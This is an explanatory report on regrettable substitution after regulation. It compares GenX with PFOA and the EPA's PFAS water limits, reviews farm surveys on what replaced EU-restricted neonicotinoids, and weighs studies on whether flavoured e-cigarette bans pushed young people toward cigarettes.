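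A reference value combines evidence of toxicity with an adjustment for missing evidence, and comparing products requires separating the two. The adjustment made GenX look more toxic in 2021, but the lack of studies of subtle effects at low doses may make it look less toxic now. The 100-fold gap between the reference values for PFOA and GenX exists partly because researchers have studied PFOA in people but have hardly done so for GenX.

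That gap will be hard to fill, because scientists learned about PFOA's effects by comparing people with different levels in their blood, and almost everyone had some. GenX leaves the body quickly, which probably makes it safer but also means that method won't work well for finding any harm.

A better comparison would use the same species, the same organ and a similar length of exposure. In a 29-day study, PFOA damaged the livers of male mice at 1 milligram per kilogram a day but not at 0.3 milligrams. In the 28-day mouse study that DuPont submitted for GenX, the highest dose that caused no harm was 0.1 milligrams. GenX was therefore about as toxic to the mouse liver as PFOA, or somewhat more so. The threefold difference could easily come from the doses each laboratory chose to test.

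People retain PFOA for years, so the same daily intake produces a much higher concentration in the body than it would with GenX. GenX is therefore probably less harmful than PFOA per nanogram swallowed, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much, and 100 times is not an estimate of the difference.

PFBS has a more consistent record. Its 2021 reference value of 300 nanograms, listed in Sidley's *PFAS Strategic Roadmap*, was 15 times the value for PFOS at the time. The EPA has since cut the PFOS value to 0.1 nanograms, so the gap has grown to 3,000-fold. The size of the gap is unreliable for the same reasons, but PFBS still has the more lenient value.

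### What blood levels show

The EPA reported in 2016 that 99% of Americans tested between 1999 and 2012 had PFOA in their blood. In NHANES, the national health survey, average blood levels fell by roughly 70% for PFOA and more than 80% for PFOS between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018. These declines are strong evidence that exposure dropped, because both chemicals stay in the body for years.

The 2006 programme is responsible for only some of this decline. American companies last reported making PFOS in 2002, and PFOA levels had also begun to fall before 2006. People still take in PFOA from old and imported products, contaminated food and water, and other PFAS that break down into it. If Americans had taken in no more PFOA after 2006, their levels would have halved every 2.3 years and fallen by about 97% by 2018.

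Blood tests are much less informative about the substitutes. Researchers took blood from 344 residents of Wilmington, a city downstream of the Fayetteville factory, between November 2017 and May 2018 and found no GenX above the reporting limit of 2 nanograms per millilitre. But the sampling coincided with efforts to control the discharges, and nobody knew whether the participants were still drinking tap water.

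The result still suggests that GenX clears much faster than PFOA. Based on the EPA's 2016 clearance figure, someone who drank water with 631 parts per trillion of PFOA for years would have had about 140 nanograms per millilitre of blood, and most of it would have remained six months after exposure ended. The result doesn't show that GenX did no harm while people were drinking it. Chemours has reported plasma samples with up to 51.2 nanograms of GenX per millilitre, without saying whose they were.

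Nationally, researchers found GenX in the urine of about 1.2% of 2,682 people tested in 2013–2014. Urine tests are a poor measure of exposure to many PFAS. Fewer than 0.1% of the same people had detectable PFOA or PFOS in their urine, but more than 98% had them in their blood. Water monitoring is therefore better evidence of exposure to GenX than urine or blood tests.

### The American drinking-water limit

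In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water (EPA, 2024). The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion each for GenX, PFHxS and PFNA. For mixtures of GenX, PFHxS, PFNA and PFBS, a water company must also calculate a "hazard index" by dividing the concentration of each chemical by its own health-based level and adding the results. The total must be no more than 1. In 2013, the average GenX concentration at the worst-affected Cape Fear plant was 63 times the 2024 limit.

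The reference value for PFOA is 100 times lower than the one for GenX, but the gap between their legal limits is much smaller. In its 2016 advisory, the EPA converted a reference value to a water concentration by assuming that people drink 0.054 litres per kilogram a day and get a fifth of their allowable intake from water. For GenX, this gives *3 ÷ 0.054 × 0.2*, or about 11 parts per trillion, which is close to the legal limit. For PFOA, the same calculation gives about 0.1. The legal limit for PFOA is far higher, at 4 parts per trillion, because that is about the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure reliably.

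The GenX limit may not last. The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker kept at Harvard, lists the steps:

- **September 2025:** the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limits for GenX and the other three chemicals.
- **January 2026:** the court refused to do so without a full hearing.
- **May 2026:** the EPA proposed to rescind the limits itself, and to let water companies apply for two more years to meet those for PFOA and PFOS.
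- **September 2026:** the court heard the case.

According to Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, the EPA had finalised neither proposal by 21 November 2026, so the GenX limit was still law. Water companies don't have to meet it until April 2029.

The EPA says it proposes to remove the limits because it wrongly issued them before completing a required decision on whether to regulate these chemicals, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026). HealthDay's *Rollback of PFAS Drinking Water Standards Raises Safety Fears* (2026) reported that the agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the chemicals might warrant even stricter standards later. The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections* quoted him describing PFOA and PFOS as "two of the best-studied PFAS". Whatever the motive, the proposal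 would create a scrutiny penalty by keeping limits on these two older chemicals while removing them from two of the main replacements.

### Was GenX a regrettable substitute?

The phase-out clearly moved use away from PFOA, and DuPont adopted GenX as part of its commitment to the programme, but the amount of use that moved is unknown. Companies gave the EPA the detailed figures as confidential business information, and the agency doesn't know which products manufacturers make with GenX.

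GenX was also much less studied when the switch began. DuPont had run short animal tests on it, while researchers had been studying PFOA in animals, workers and the general population.

It is not yet clear whether GenX is as harmful as PFOA. Mouse studies suggest that the two are similarly toxic to the liver, but people excrete GenX faster, which should make a given intake less dangerous. The 2021 reference values made the switch to GenX look regrettable because of a safety factor, while the 2024 values make it look like a success partly because studies are missing.

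Total harm nationwide probably fell. Nearly everyone had PFOA in their bodies, their levels dropped substantially, and there is little sign that as many people now take in similar amounts of GenX. People who drank from the Cape Fear River may have fared worse. The factory was already releasing GenX as a by-product before the phase-out, so some of their exposure would have happened anyway, but nobody has measured how much.

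GenX breaks down as slowly as PFOA. Groundwater around the Fayetteville factory still carries it into streams, and researchers have found traces in Arctic seawater. Continued releases will add to what is already there, so even a less toxic substitute could eventually do more harm. This is one reason some scientists want to restrict all PFAS together.

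## Neonicotinoid restrictions in the EU: what farm surveys and pesticide records show

As with PFAS, regulators restricted neonicotinoids substance by substance. These insecticides made up more than a quarter of global insecticide sales in 2014. In 2013 the EU restricted three of them (clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam) but left two close relatives, thiacloprid and acetamiprid, on sale. Researchers then asked farmers what they were using instead, so the evidence on substitution is unusually direct. There is much less evidence on whether the restrictions helped bees.

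### Seed coatings and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that attach to receptors on insects' nerve cells and overstimulate the cells. Seed companies coat seed with a small amount before farmers sow it. The chemical dissolves in soil water, the roots take it up and the sap carries it through the plant, so an insect that bites the seedling gets a dose. Insecticides that spread through a plant this way are called "systemic".

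Coating seed with neonicotinoids saves spraying, but farmers have to choose coated seed before they know whether pests will come. By 2011, American farmers were sowing 79 to 100% of their maize hectares with coated seed, according to *Large-scale deployment of seed treatments has driven rapid increase in use*. The crop takes up only about 5% of the insecticide, and most of the rest disperses into the environment. Some of what the plant takes up reaches its pollen and nectar, which bees eat.

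The EU restricted neonicotinoids after its food safety authority, EFSA, assessed the risks to bees in January 2013. Evidence from farmland is mixed. *Evidence for Pollinator cost and farming benefits of neonicotinoid seed coatings* (2015) compared honeybee losses across England and Wales over 11 years with the use of imidacloprid on oilseed rape (canola), and found more dead colonies where farmers had used more of it. This is a correlation, and regions also differ in weather and bee diseases. In the largest field experiment, *Country-specific effects of neonicotinoid pesticides on honey bees and wild bees* (2017), Woodcock and colleagues sowed coated and uncoated oilseed rape in three countries. Honeybee colonies near the coated crop were smaller after winter in Hungary, but not in Germany.

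### The EU rules and their exceptions

From December 2013, farmers could no longer use the three substances on maize, oilseed rape or sunflower, except as sprays after flowering. The strictest limits did not apply to sugar beet because it attracts fewer bees. In April 2018, member states voted to restrict all three substances to greenhouses. Farmers Weekly's *Total neonics ban sparks calls for urgent action on pests* reported a phase-out of about eight months.

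EU law also lets a national government authorise a banned pesticide for up to 120 days in an emergency. Romania did so for coated maize and sunflower seed three years in a row. In 2015 the UK allowed coated oilseed rape seed on about 30,000 hectares, 5% of England's crop. Many governments granted emergency authorisations, especially for oilseed rape and sugar beet, according to EASAC's *Neonicotinoids in sustainable pest control* (2023), a report by Europe's national science academies.

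In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed most of this route. In a case brought by Belgian campaigners and a beekeeper, it ruled that governments could not use emergency authorisations to allow coated seed that the EU had expressly banned. The ruling didn't apply in Britain, which had left the EU.

### What 800 farmers did instead

For *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management* (2017), Kathage, Castañera and colleagues surveyed 100 farmers in each of eight regions in seven countries about their insecticide use in two seasons before the restrictions and one after. All the farmers had used neonicotinoids or fipronil, another insecticide that the EU restricted at about the same time.

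Farmers' response to the restrictions depended on whether they could buy seed with a different coating. In Aquitaine, France, the share of maize growers using seed coated with thiacloprid rose from 5% to 90% in a year. In Andalusia, most sunflower growers switched to tefluthrin, a pyrethroid. This older class of insecticide keeps insect nerves firing by a different mechanism. Oilseed rape growers had almost no alternative coating, so most sowed bare seed and sprayed more. In the East of England, the share using pyrethroid sprays or soil treatments rose from 59% to 95%, and the rest used no spray.

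Kathage and colleagues also calculated a treatment index, which counts each active substance every time a farmer sprays it or applies it to the soil. The index leaves out seed coatings, so it includes the new sprays but not the treatment they replaced. The last two columns below roughly correct for this by adding one treatment for each farmer who used insecticide-coated seed.

| Region and crop | Sprays and soil treatments, 2012 | 2014 | Coatings included, 2012 | 2014 |
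|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of England, oilseed rape | 0.74 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 3.45 |
| Eastern Germany, oilseed rape | 2.32 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 3.14 |
| Czech Republic, oilseed rape | 3.60 | 4.36 | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Aquitaine, maize | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.78 |
| Northern Great Plain (Hungary), sunflower | 0.23 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.89 |

If seed coatings are not counted, insecticide use rose everywhere in the table. When they are counted, it doubled in the East of England, rose in Aquitaine, barely changed in the Czech Republic and fell in the other two. The correction for coatings is crude because the survey gives the share of farmers who used coated seed, not the share of land. Many German coatings also contained a second insecticide, so the 2012 total there is probably too low.

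The survey has other limits. It covers only one season after the restrictions, and farmers had to remember what they used up to three seasons earlier. Czech growers were already spraying more in 2013, before the rule took effect. In Hungary the switch to bare seed also happened a year early, probably because seed companies didn't want to be left with stock they couldn't sell.

### Oilseed rape in England

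In the university-funded study *A further investigation into the impact of the ban on neonicotinoid seed*, Scott and Bilsborrow (2017) followed English growers for a second season. In 2014/15 farmers used an estimated 33,957 kilograms of active substance against the cabbage stem flea beetle, the main pest that neonicotinoid seed coatings had controlled, which Scott and Bilsborrow described as a 2.5-fold increase in autumn insecticide use. The next year the figure fell to 17,536 kilograms, and the average number of sprays per crop from 2.0 to 1.4. Pyrethroids made up 85% of the weight.

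Spraying fell even though the share of the crop lost to the flea beetle rose from 3% to 5%. Farmers resowed most of that land. Scott and Bilsborrow suggested that farmers sprayed less because they were growing less oilseed rape and knew that pyrethroids were losing their effect. Researchers first found pyrethroid-resistant flea beetles in Germany in 2008, so the ban didn't create the resistance, but heavier spraying favours resistant insects. Coston (2021), in *Quantifying the impacts of the neonicotinoid restriction on oilseed rape pest control*, reported that the beetle was resistant to the only synthetic alternative still licensed in the UK.

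The emergency authorisation of 2015 made it possible to compare farms with and without coated seed in the same four counties. Farms with coated seed sprayed about once per crop, compared with 1.9 times on farms without it. However, only eight of the sampled farms used coated seed, and they had chosen to apply for it. Six of the eight still sprayed against the beetle.

### Kilograms, sprays and lethal doses

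Pesticide statistics usually report weight, area treated or number of applications, and these measures can move in opposite directions. *Arthropod Pest Control for UK Oilseed Rape* reports that over 25 years pyrethroids made up 95% of the area sprayed with insecticide on British oilseed rape, but only 80% of the weight. Farmers therefore applied the other insecticides at nearly five times the weight per hectare. A farmer who replaces one spray of those insecticides with two pyrethroid sprays uses less insecticide by weight but makes more applications.

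Toxicity-weighted use divides the weight of each insecticide by the dose that kills half of the bees in a laboratory test, which gives the number of lethal doses that farmers have applied. But the lethal dose may be very different depending on whether a bee swallows the insecticide or touches it. For clothianidin, it is about 0.004 micrograms when swallowed and 0.044 on contact. For lambda-cyhalothrin, one of the two main pyrethroids that English growers turned to, it is about 0.9 micrograms when swallowed and 0.038 on contact.

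Suppose a farmer gives up a coating that put 20 grams of clothianidin on each hectare, and sprays 7.5 grams of lambda-cyhalothrin three times instead. These measures describe the same change:

- **Weight** rises by about an eighth, from 20 to 22.5 grams.
- **Number of treatments** triples.
- **Lethal doses by mouth** fall by 99.5%.
- **Lethal doses by contact** rise by about 30%.

The choice of measure also explains some of the alarm about neonicotinoids. When toxicity is measured by swallowed doses, neonicotinoids accounted for nearly 92% of the total toxicity to honeybees from insecticides used in American agriculture between 1992 and 2014. Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate and the fifth most widely used insecticide of the period, accounted for 1.4%.

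These figures don't measure bees' exposure to each chemical. Farmers bury coated seed in the soil, and they spray against flea beetle in autumn, when oilseed rape has no flowers and few bees visit it. Spraying in spring, close to flowering, is much more dangerous to bees. An accurate comparison would require measuring the amount of each chemical in pollen and nectar and on the flowers.

### What neonicotinoids had replaced

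In the United States, the reverse substitution occurred as farmers adopted neonicotinoid-coated maize seed. Using more than 89,000 farm-level surveys over 17 years, Perry and Moschini (2019) found in *Neonicotinoids in U.S. Maize* that plots sown with coated seed were 52% less likely to receive a pyrethroid and 47% less likely to receive an organophosphate. They concluded that the change had increased the risk to honeybees but reduced it for mammals, birds and fish. A ban could therefore help bees but harm other animals.

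The sample is far larger than those in the European surveys, though farmers who chose coated seed may have differed from those who didn't. The result suggests that farmers would not replace every banned coating with a spray, because many of the coated fields would never have needed one. Coated seed also poses a risk to birds. Griffith (2023), summarizing the EPA's assessment for Vermont's agriculture agency, lists animals eating the seed among the highest risks on land, particularly with small seeds, which carry more insecticide for their weight.

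Neonicotinoids were themselves substitutes for older insecticides. In Britain they replaced lindane, an organochlorine seed treatment. After the US government banned some uses of organophosphates, manufacturers expanded sales of neonicotinoids and pyrethroids. *Project TENDR* calls the US shift a regrettable substitution, citing emerging evidence that both classes may harm children's developing brains.

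### Older sprays and newer systemic insecticides

Most of the switching in European oilseed rape was back to familiar insecticides. Pyrethroids had been the main insecticide on the British crop since 1995. As with cadmium in children's jewellery, their harm, in this case to insects, was already known, but the rule didn't cover them. Kathage and colleagues point out, however, that after 2013 researchers paid less attention to the alternatives than to the restricted chemicals. Although pyrethroids are old, there is less recent work on how they affect pollinators on real farms.

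Thiacloprid kills honeybees only at doses thousands of times higher than clothianidin does, so the switch to it in French maize was probably an improvement for bees. But farmers who adopted it took on a different risk. Regulators had already listed thiacloprid as a candidate for replacement because it can disrupt hormones, according to Labcorp's *What you need to know about neonicotinoids and the EU*, and the EU withdrew its approval in 2020.

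The closest parallel to BPS or GenX is sulfoxaflor, a newer systemic insecticide that acts on the same nerve receptors as neonicotinoids. Siviter, Brown and Leadbeater reported in *Sulfoxaflor exposure reduces bumblebee reproductive success* (2018) that exposed bumblebee colonies produced fewer offspring able to breed. The EU restricted sulfoxaflor to greenhouses in 2022. None of the main switches in the survey involved it, so it is more an example of a possible regrettable substitution than of what European farmers did.

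### Estimates of the cost

The highest figures come from a study commissioned by Bayer and Syngenta, which sold the restricted products. Noleppa's *Ex-Post Impact Assessment of the Neonicotinoid Ban in EU Oilseed Rape Production* estimated an average yield loss of 4%, or 912,000 tonnes, and losses of about €510 million a year, which is nearly €80 a hectare across the EU's roughly 6.5 million hectares of oilseed rape. Scott and Bilsborrow's totals for England, £22 million and then £18.4 million, come to about £35 a hectare, and England was one of the areas with the worst beetle problems.

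Much of the gap between the estimates may come from what each study counted. Scott and Bilsborrow included sprays, resowing and abandoned land, but not lower yields in the fields that survived. Most of the losses Noleppa estimated are lost revenue, and yields are hard to attribute to a single cause. Kathage and colleagues collected yield data but declined to draw conclusions about the restrictions from it because so many other things affect a harvest.

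Seed World's *Neonicotinoid Ban Hits Farmers & Environment* also reported Noleppa's estimate of a five-fold rise in pyrethroid use. Kathage's index rose about five-fold in the East of England, but by only a third in eastern Germany.

*An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation* reports that the ban had no major effect on yields or total oilseed rape area in Sweden, possibly because winters are harsher and there is less pyrethroid resistance. The NFU's *Another week, another study on pesticides and bees* objected that Swedish farmers had moved away from spring oilseed rape, which a national total would hide. The NFU represents English and Welsh farmers, but its criticism is fair.

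The UK's oilseed rape area fell from 756,000 hectares in 2011/12 to 579,000 in 2015/16, but the decline began before farmers lost neonicotinoid seed coatings. Among the English farms that cut back, 57 cited crop rotation, 26 cited price and 17 cited the beetle. The ban had more serious effects later, as resistance spread. Smith, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges facing the management of pesticide resistance*, blame resistant beetles and weevils for a substantial loss of acreage. Most of these researchers work for pesticide companies, but Coston's thesis also found that the ban had increased pest pressure and reduced the area grown. Smith and colleagues describe a trial in which non-chemical methods reduced spraying on oilseed rape but spraying on neighbouring barley and peas rose, an increase that a survey of oilseed rape alone would miss.

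### Whether bees and birds benefited

The EU restrictions clearly shifted pesticide use. In the three surveyed regions that grew oilseed rape, 88% to 97% of farmers stopped using neonicotinoid-coated seed within a season, and most of them sprayed more. The main replacements were already known, although researchers had stopped studying them as closely, so farmers mostly did not switch to less-studied products.

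The sprays are probably less dangerous than the coatings to bees that feed on the flowering crop, because the coating gets into nectar and the autumn sprays mostly don't. They may be worse for ground beetles, spiders and other invertebrates living in the field in autumn, and for fish if the spray reaches a stream. There is no agreed way to weigh harm to ground beetles against harm to bee colonies, so the formula has no single value of *r*.

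Nobody has measured how the restrictions have affected bees and other beneficial insects overall. Most of the large studies of neonicotinoids and bees use data from before the ban. For example, *Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees* covers England from 1994 to 2010. Kathage and colleagues asked farmers whether they had noticed any change in beneficial insects, and in seven of the eight regions at least 90% had not. The researchers gave these answers little weight because many farmers may not be trained to judge this.

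In *Weak recovery of insectivorous bird populations after ban of neonicotinoids in France* (2025), Perrot and colleagues compared volunteer bird counts from before and after the 2018 ban and found that insect-eating birds had increased by 2 to 3%. Weather or changes in farming could account for this small increase over four years. It could also be the start of a slow recovery, because neonicotinoids can stay in soil for years after farmers stop planting coated seed.

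Some of the harm may also have moved abroad. *An overview of agricultural neonicotinoid regulation* reports that imports of oilseed rape rose as growers turned to other crops, and Canada, a major exporter, still allows neonicotinoid seed coatings. European bee counts would not detect any harm to bees that feed on the Canadian crop.

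## E-cigarette flavour bans and premarket review: what sales and smoking data show

Nobody has measured whether the EU's neonicotinoid rules left bees better off. Tobacco is easier to study because large surveys regularly track smoking and vaping among Americans, and shops record their sales. Since 2019, several American states have banned flavoured e-cigarettes, mainly to stop teenagers from taking up vaping. Researchers have used the surveys and sales records to study whether the bans led some vapers to switch to cigarettes.

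An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales. Nothing burns, so the user avoids most of the toxic products of burning tobacco. The substitute for a restricted e-cigarette is the cigarette, which, like the cadmium in children's jewellery, was already known to be harmful.

### Old cigarettes and new e-cigarettes

American law treats a tobacco product as "new" if it was not on sale on 15 February 2007 or if its maker has changed it since. Cigarettes that were already on sale can stay on the market. A company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette must first convince the FDA that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In practice, the company has to show that the product helps adult smokers switch or quit without attracting teenagers (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, Associated Press).

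E-cigarettes reached American shops only in 2007, according to CBS News' *Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults OK'd by FDA* (2026), so nearly all of them count as new. A cigarette brand from 2006 never had to pass premarket review, although smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year. Peter Huber's complaint that the law requires proof for new products but exempts old ones fits tobacco better than it fits most chemicals.

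The FDA has a reason to be strict with e-cigarettes. They are an improvement only for people who would otherwise smoke, and a flavour that persuades smokers to switch may also persuade non-smokers to start. But premarket review does not apply to long-established cigarette brands, so smokers can keep buying those while the FDA decides whether an e-cigarette is good enough to be sold.

### How harmful vaping is compared with smoking

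The estimate economists use most for the harm of vaping relative to smoking comes from a survey of experts. On average, the experts thought that vaping reduces quality-adjusted life expectancy (years of life weighted by health) by 37% as much as smoking does, according to *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024). The experts disagreed a good deal. The median was 25%, and some much higher answers raised the average.

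These estimates are opinions about a product that nobody has yet used for 40 years. Researchers have linked vaping to heart and lung problems, but many vapers used to smoke, so it is hard to tell which habit caused them. Few experts doubt that cigarettes are more harmful. If the survey is roughly right, a year of smoking does between 2.7 and 4 times as much harm as a year of vaping, and a flavour ban increases total harm if more than about 25% to 37% of the vaping it prevents is replaced by smoking.

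### Measuring the effect of a ban

Difference-in-differences compares the change in smoking rates in places that adopted a ban with the change over the same period in places that didn't. Smoking among young Americans was falling everywhere, so simply comparing rates before and after a ban would be misleading.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, used this method on six states whose permanent bans began between December 2019 and July 2020. In those states, the average share of 18- to 24-year-olds who smoked fell from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. In the states without bans, it fell from 12.1% to 6.3%, a drop of 5.8 points. The estimated effect of the bans is the difference between the two drops:

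*5.8 − 2.9 = 2.9 percentage points more smoking*

Their regression, which also gives a margin of error, puts the increase at 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.5.

The method assumes that, without the bans, smoking would have fallen by the same number of points in both groups. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before 2019, but the two groups started from very different levels. If smoking in the states with bans had fallen by 5.8 points, as it did elsewhere, only 0.9% of their young adults would still have been smoking in 2023, which is implausible. If it had instead fallen by the same proportion as elsewhere, 48%, it would have reached 3.5%, just 0.3 points below the actual figure. The estimated effect is therefore large if the comparison uses points and almost zero if it uses proportions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that smoking may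 already have been so low in these states that it had less room to fall.

They also found that most of the extra smoking was among people who vaped or used to vape, as one would expect if vapers were switching to cigarettes. This is useful evidence, but the bans could also have produced this pattern by persuading non-smokers to give up vaping. Smokers would then make up a larger share of the remaining vapers even if nobody had taken up cigarettes.

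### San Francisco's high schools

Much of this argument began with a study of one city, San Francisco, which banned sales of all flavoured tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes, in 2018. *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales* (Friedman, 2021) used surveys from 2011 to 2019 to compare high-school pupils under 18 in San Francisco with those in seven other school districts. Smoking rates in the two groups followed similar trends until the ban. In 2019, 6.2% of the San Francisco pupils had smoked in the past month, compared with 2.8% in the other districts.

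After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and other tobacco policies, Friedman estimated that the ban had multiplied the odds of smoking (the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers) by 2.24, with a confidence interval of 1.42 to 3.53. Her estimate was 2.01 when she limited the comparison to other Californian districts. She didn't analyse vaping, because California had legalised recreational cannabis in the same year and the survey didn't distinguish between vaping nicotine and vaping cannabis.

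The main criticism of Friedman's study concerned timing. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* (Cadham, Liber and colleagues, 2022) describes a critique arguing that schools had surveyed the San Francisco pupils before the city began enforcing the ban. The critics also noted that vaping and smoking both seemed to fall among pupils in neighbouring Oakland after a narrower restriction, though they did no formal analysis. Friedman replied that she had used the date the ban took effect, and that the association remained. Some shops may have stopped selling flavours before they had to, but it would be surprising if smoking had doubled before enforcement began. The study also has only one city with a ban and one survey after it, so anything else that changed in San Francisco's schools that year could have produced the result.

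### Young adults across the states

Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre used a larger sample of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 who answered a national telephone survey between 2016 and 2023. Their preferred estimates come from the 31 states that asked the survey's vaping questions every time they were offered. The table compares their results with those of Cheng and colleagues for 2023.

| Study | People | Change in vaping, percentage points | Change in smoking, percentage points |
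|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre | Ages 18–29, daily use | −3.6 (−5.0 to −2.1) | +2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Cheng and colleagues | High-school pupils | −2.7 (−7.0 to 1.7) | +0.6 (−0.4 to 1.7) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 18–24 | −6.0 (−12.4 to 0.3) | +3.2 (0.9 to 5.5) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 25 and over | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) | +0.6 (−0.8 to 2.1) |

The evidence that smoking rose after flavour bans is strongest for young adults. Among pupils, Cheng and colleagues found a significant increase of 1.8 percentage points in 2021 that had mostly disappeared by 2023. They found no significant change in any year among people over 25. In *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2024) also found the clearest switch to cigarettes among people aged 18 to 20, and no effect on vaping among those aged 21 and over.

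Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre tried to account for different starting levels by dropping the ten states with the highest smoking rates, and the results held. This makes the low starting rates a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

All three of these studies also took their data on young adults from the same telephone survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a review of 21 studies, 15 linked restrictions on vaping to more smoking among young people, but many studies in this field share authors as well as data.

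### What shops sold

Sales records show what people bought without relying on self-reports. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, matched state and local flavour rules to US retail sales from January 2018 to March 2023. For every 0.7-millilitre e-cigarette pod that shops didn't sell because of the rules, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. The estimate in an earlier version, *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, was 12.

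Eleven to 15 extra cigarettes for each pod not sold is a very high rate of switching. A pod of the common 5% strength holds about 35 milligrams of nicotine, so users get 7 to 28 milligrams if they absorb 20% to 80% of it. At 1 to 2 milligrams per cigarette, 11 to 15 cigarettes provide 11 to 30 milligrams. The extra cigarettes would therefore replace roughly all the nicotine from the missing pod, even though some vapers surely quit or bought from somewhere else. Vaping360, a trade site, points out that the sales data leave out vape shops and online sellers. If people moved to those sellers, vaping fell by less than recorded sales did, and each pod people actually gave up would correspond to more than 11 to 15 cigarettes. This makes it more likely that something besides the flavour rules also raised cigarette sales in those places.

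The absorption figures come from *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026), a working paper on Canada, which is a useful comparison because it banned menthol cigarettes nationwide. Between the year to June 2019 and the year to June 2023, monthly cigarette sales per person fell from 64.6 to 37.2 in provinces without flavour restrictions, and from 55.3 to 37.9 in provinces that adopted them. Sales fell less in the provinces that adopted restrictions, both in number of cigarettes and in percentage terms (31% against 42%). Because this holds on both measures and the two groups started at similar levels, the objection about starting levels is much weaker here.

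Davis and colleagues' main model estimates that the Canadian flavour restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6%, and another method gives 21.5%. The trends before the restrictions don't match perfectly in the main model, which they say "calls for caution". The data cover only nine provinces and only legal cigarettes. Canada has a sizeable contraband market, and pandemic travel limits may have pushed some smokers back to legal shops at about the time the restrictions began.

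Satchell, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of two state-level approaches to restricting the sale of flavored*, found no rise in cigarette sales. They compared Massachusetts, which restricted menthol cigarettes as well as flavoured vapes, and New Jersey, which restricted only vapes, with Pennsylvania and Virginia. Menthol cigarette sales in Massachusetts fell by 95%, and sales of ordinary cigarettes fell too. New Jersey's cigarette sales didn't change significantly, but sales of cigars with flavours such as spice, dessert and alcohol nearly quintupled.

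These researchers work for the American Heart Association and Truth Initiative, which both campaign for such laws. The bigger problem is that the data end in September 2020, so they cover only about three months of the Massachusetts cigarette rule and less than five months of New Jersey's rule, all during the pandemic.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from counting sales in only one state. When a Massachusetts smoker starts buying menthol cigarettes in New Hampshire, Massachusetts sales fall even though he smokes as much as before. The same happens when people buy flavoured vapes over the border. Surveys avoid this problem because they record what people use, wherever they bought it.

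Banning menthol cigarettes along with flavoured vapes would probably prevent less switching to smoking than campaigners hope, because many vapers seem to switch to non-menthol cigarettes. Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking* reports that menthol brands accounted for only 29% of the increase in cigarette sales in the working paper by Friedman, Liber and colleagues. The Canadian results also suggest that vapers switch to smoking where menthol cigarettes are banned. Leaving menthol vapes on sale may be more effective. Maryland's rule did this, and also exempted the refillable devices that many adults prefer. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre found that both vaping and smoking fell there, but Cheng and colleagues found more smoking among Maryland's young people.

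Another reason is that many vapers change flavour. Ali, Vallone and colleagues (2022) reported in *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* that in New York, Rhode Island and Washington, sales of tobacco-flavoured vapes rose by an amount equal to 41% to 49% of the total fall in vape sales. In Massachusetts, which had briefly banned all vapes, sales of every flavour fell. A study that tracks only flavoured products will miss people who switch to tobacco flavour, and one that combines flavour bans with full bans will average very different responses.

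### The gain that bans seek

Flavour bans are meant to reduce youth vaping. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA's Authorization of Fruit-Flavored Glas E-Cigarettes Is Big Step Backward* (2026) says that nearly 90% of young vapers use flavoured products and that fruit is the most popular flavour. It is reasonable to expect that some young people would not start vaping without flavours.

Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026), in *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults*, followed people who had never vaped. In the four states with bans that they studied, 10.9% of 18- to 24-year-olds had started vaping between surveys before the bans. The bans cut this rate by an estimated 6.05 percentage points, with an interval of 0.90 to 11.21. That would be a large benefit, but the interval is wide and the samples are small. In the last quarter of 2021, the data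 for the states with bans came from 105 young adults, two of whom had started vaping.

They found no significant change among adolescents, the group the bans were mainly meant to protect. Adolescents can't legally buy vapes, so many already get them from friends, online or in other states. Cotti and colleagues, however, found that frequent and daily vaping among young people fell by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

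Cheng and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2023 the share of high-school pupils who vaped fell from 24.1% to 14.0% in states with flavour bans and from 24.6% to 17.2% in states without them. The bans therefore explain at most about a quarter of the fall in the states that adopted them.

### The federal limits that spared disposables

A separate substitution took place within vaping. In January 2020 the FDA said it would act against companies selling prefilled cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Juul had made these products popular with teenagers. The policy didn't cover disposable e-cigarettes, which come already filled and are thrown away when empty.

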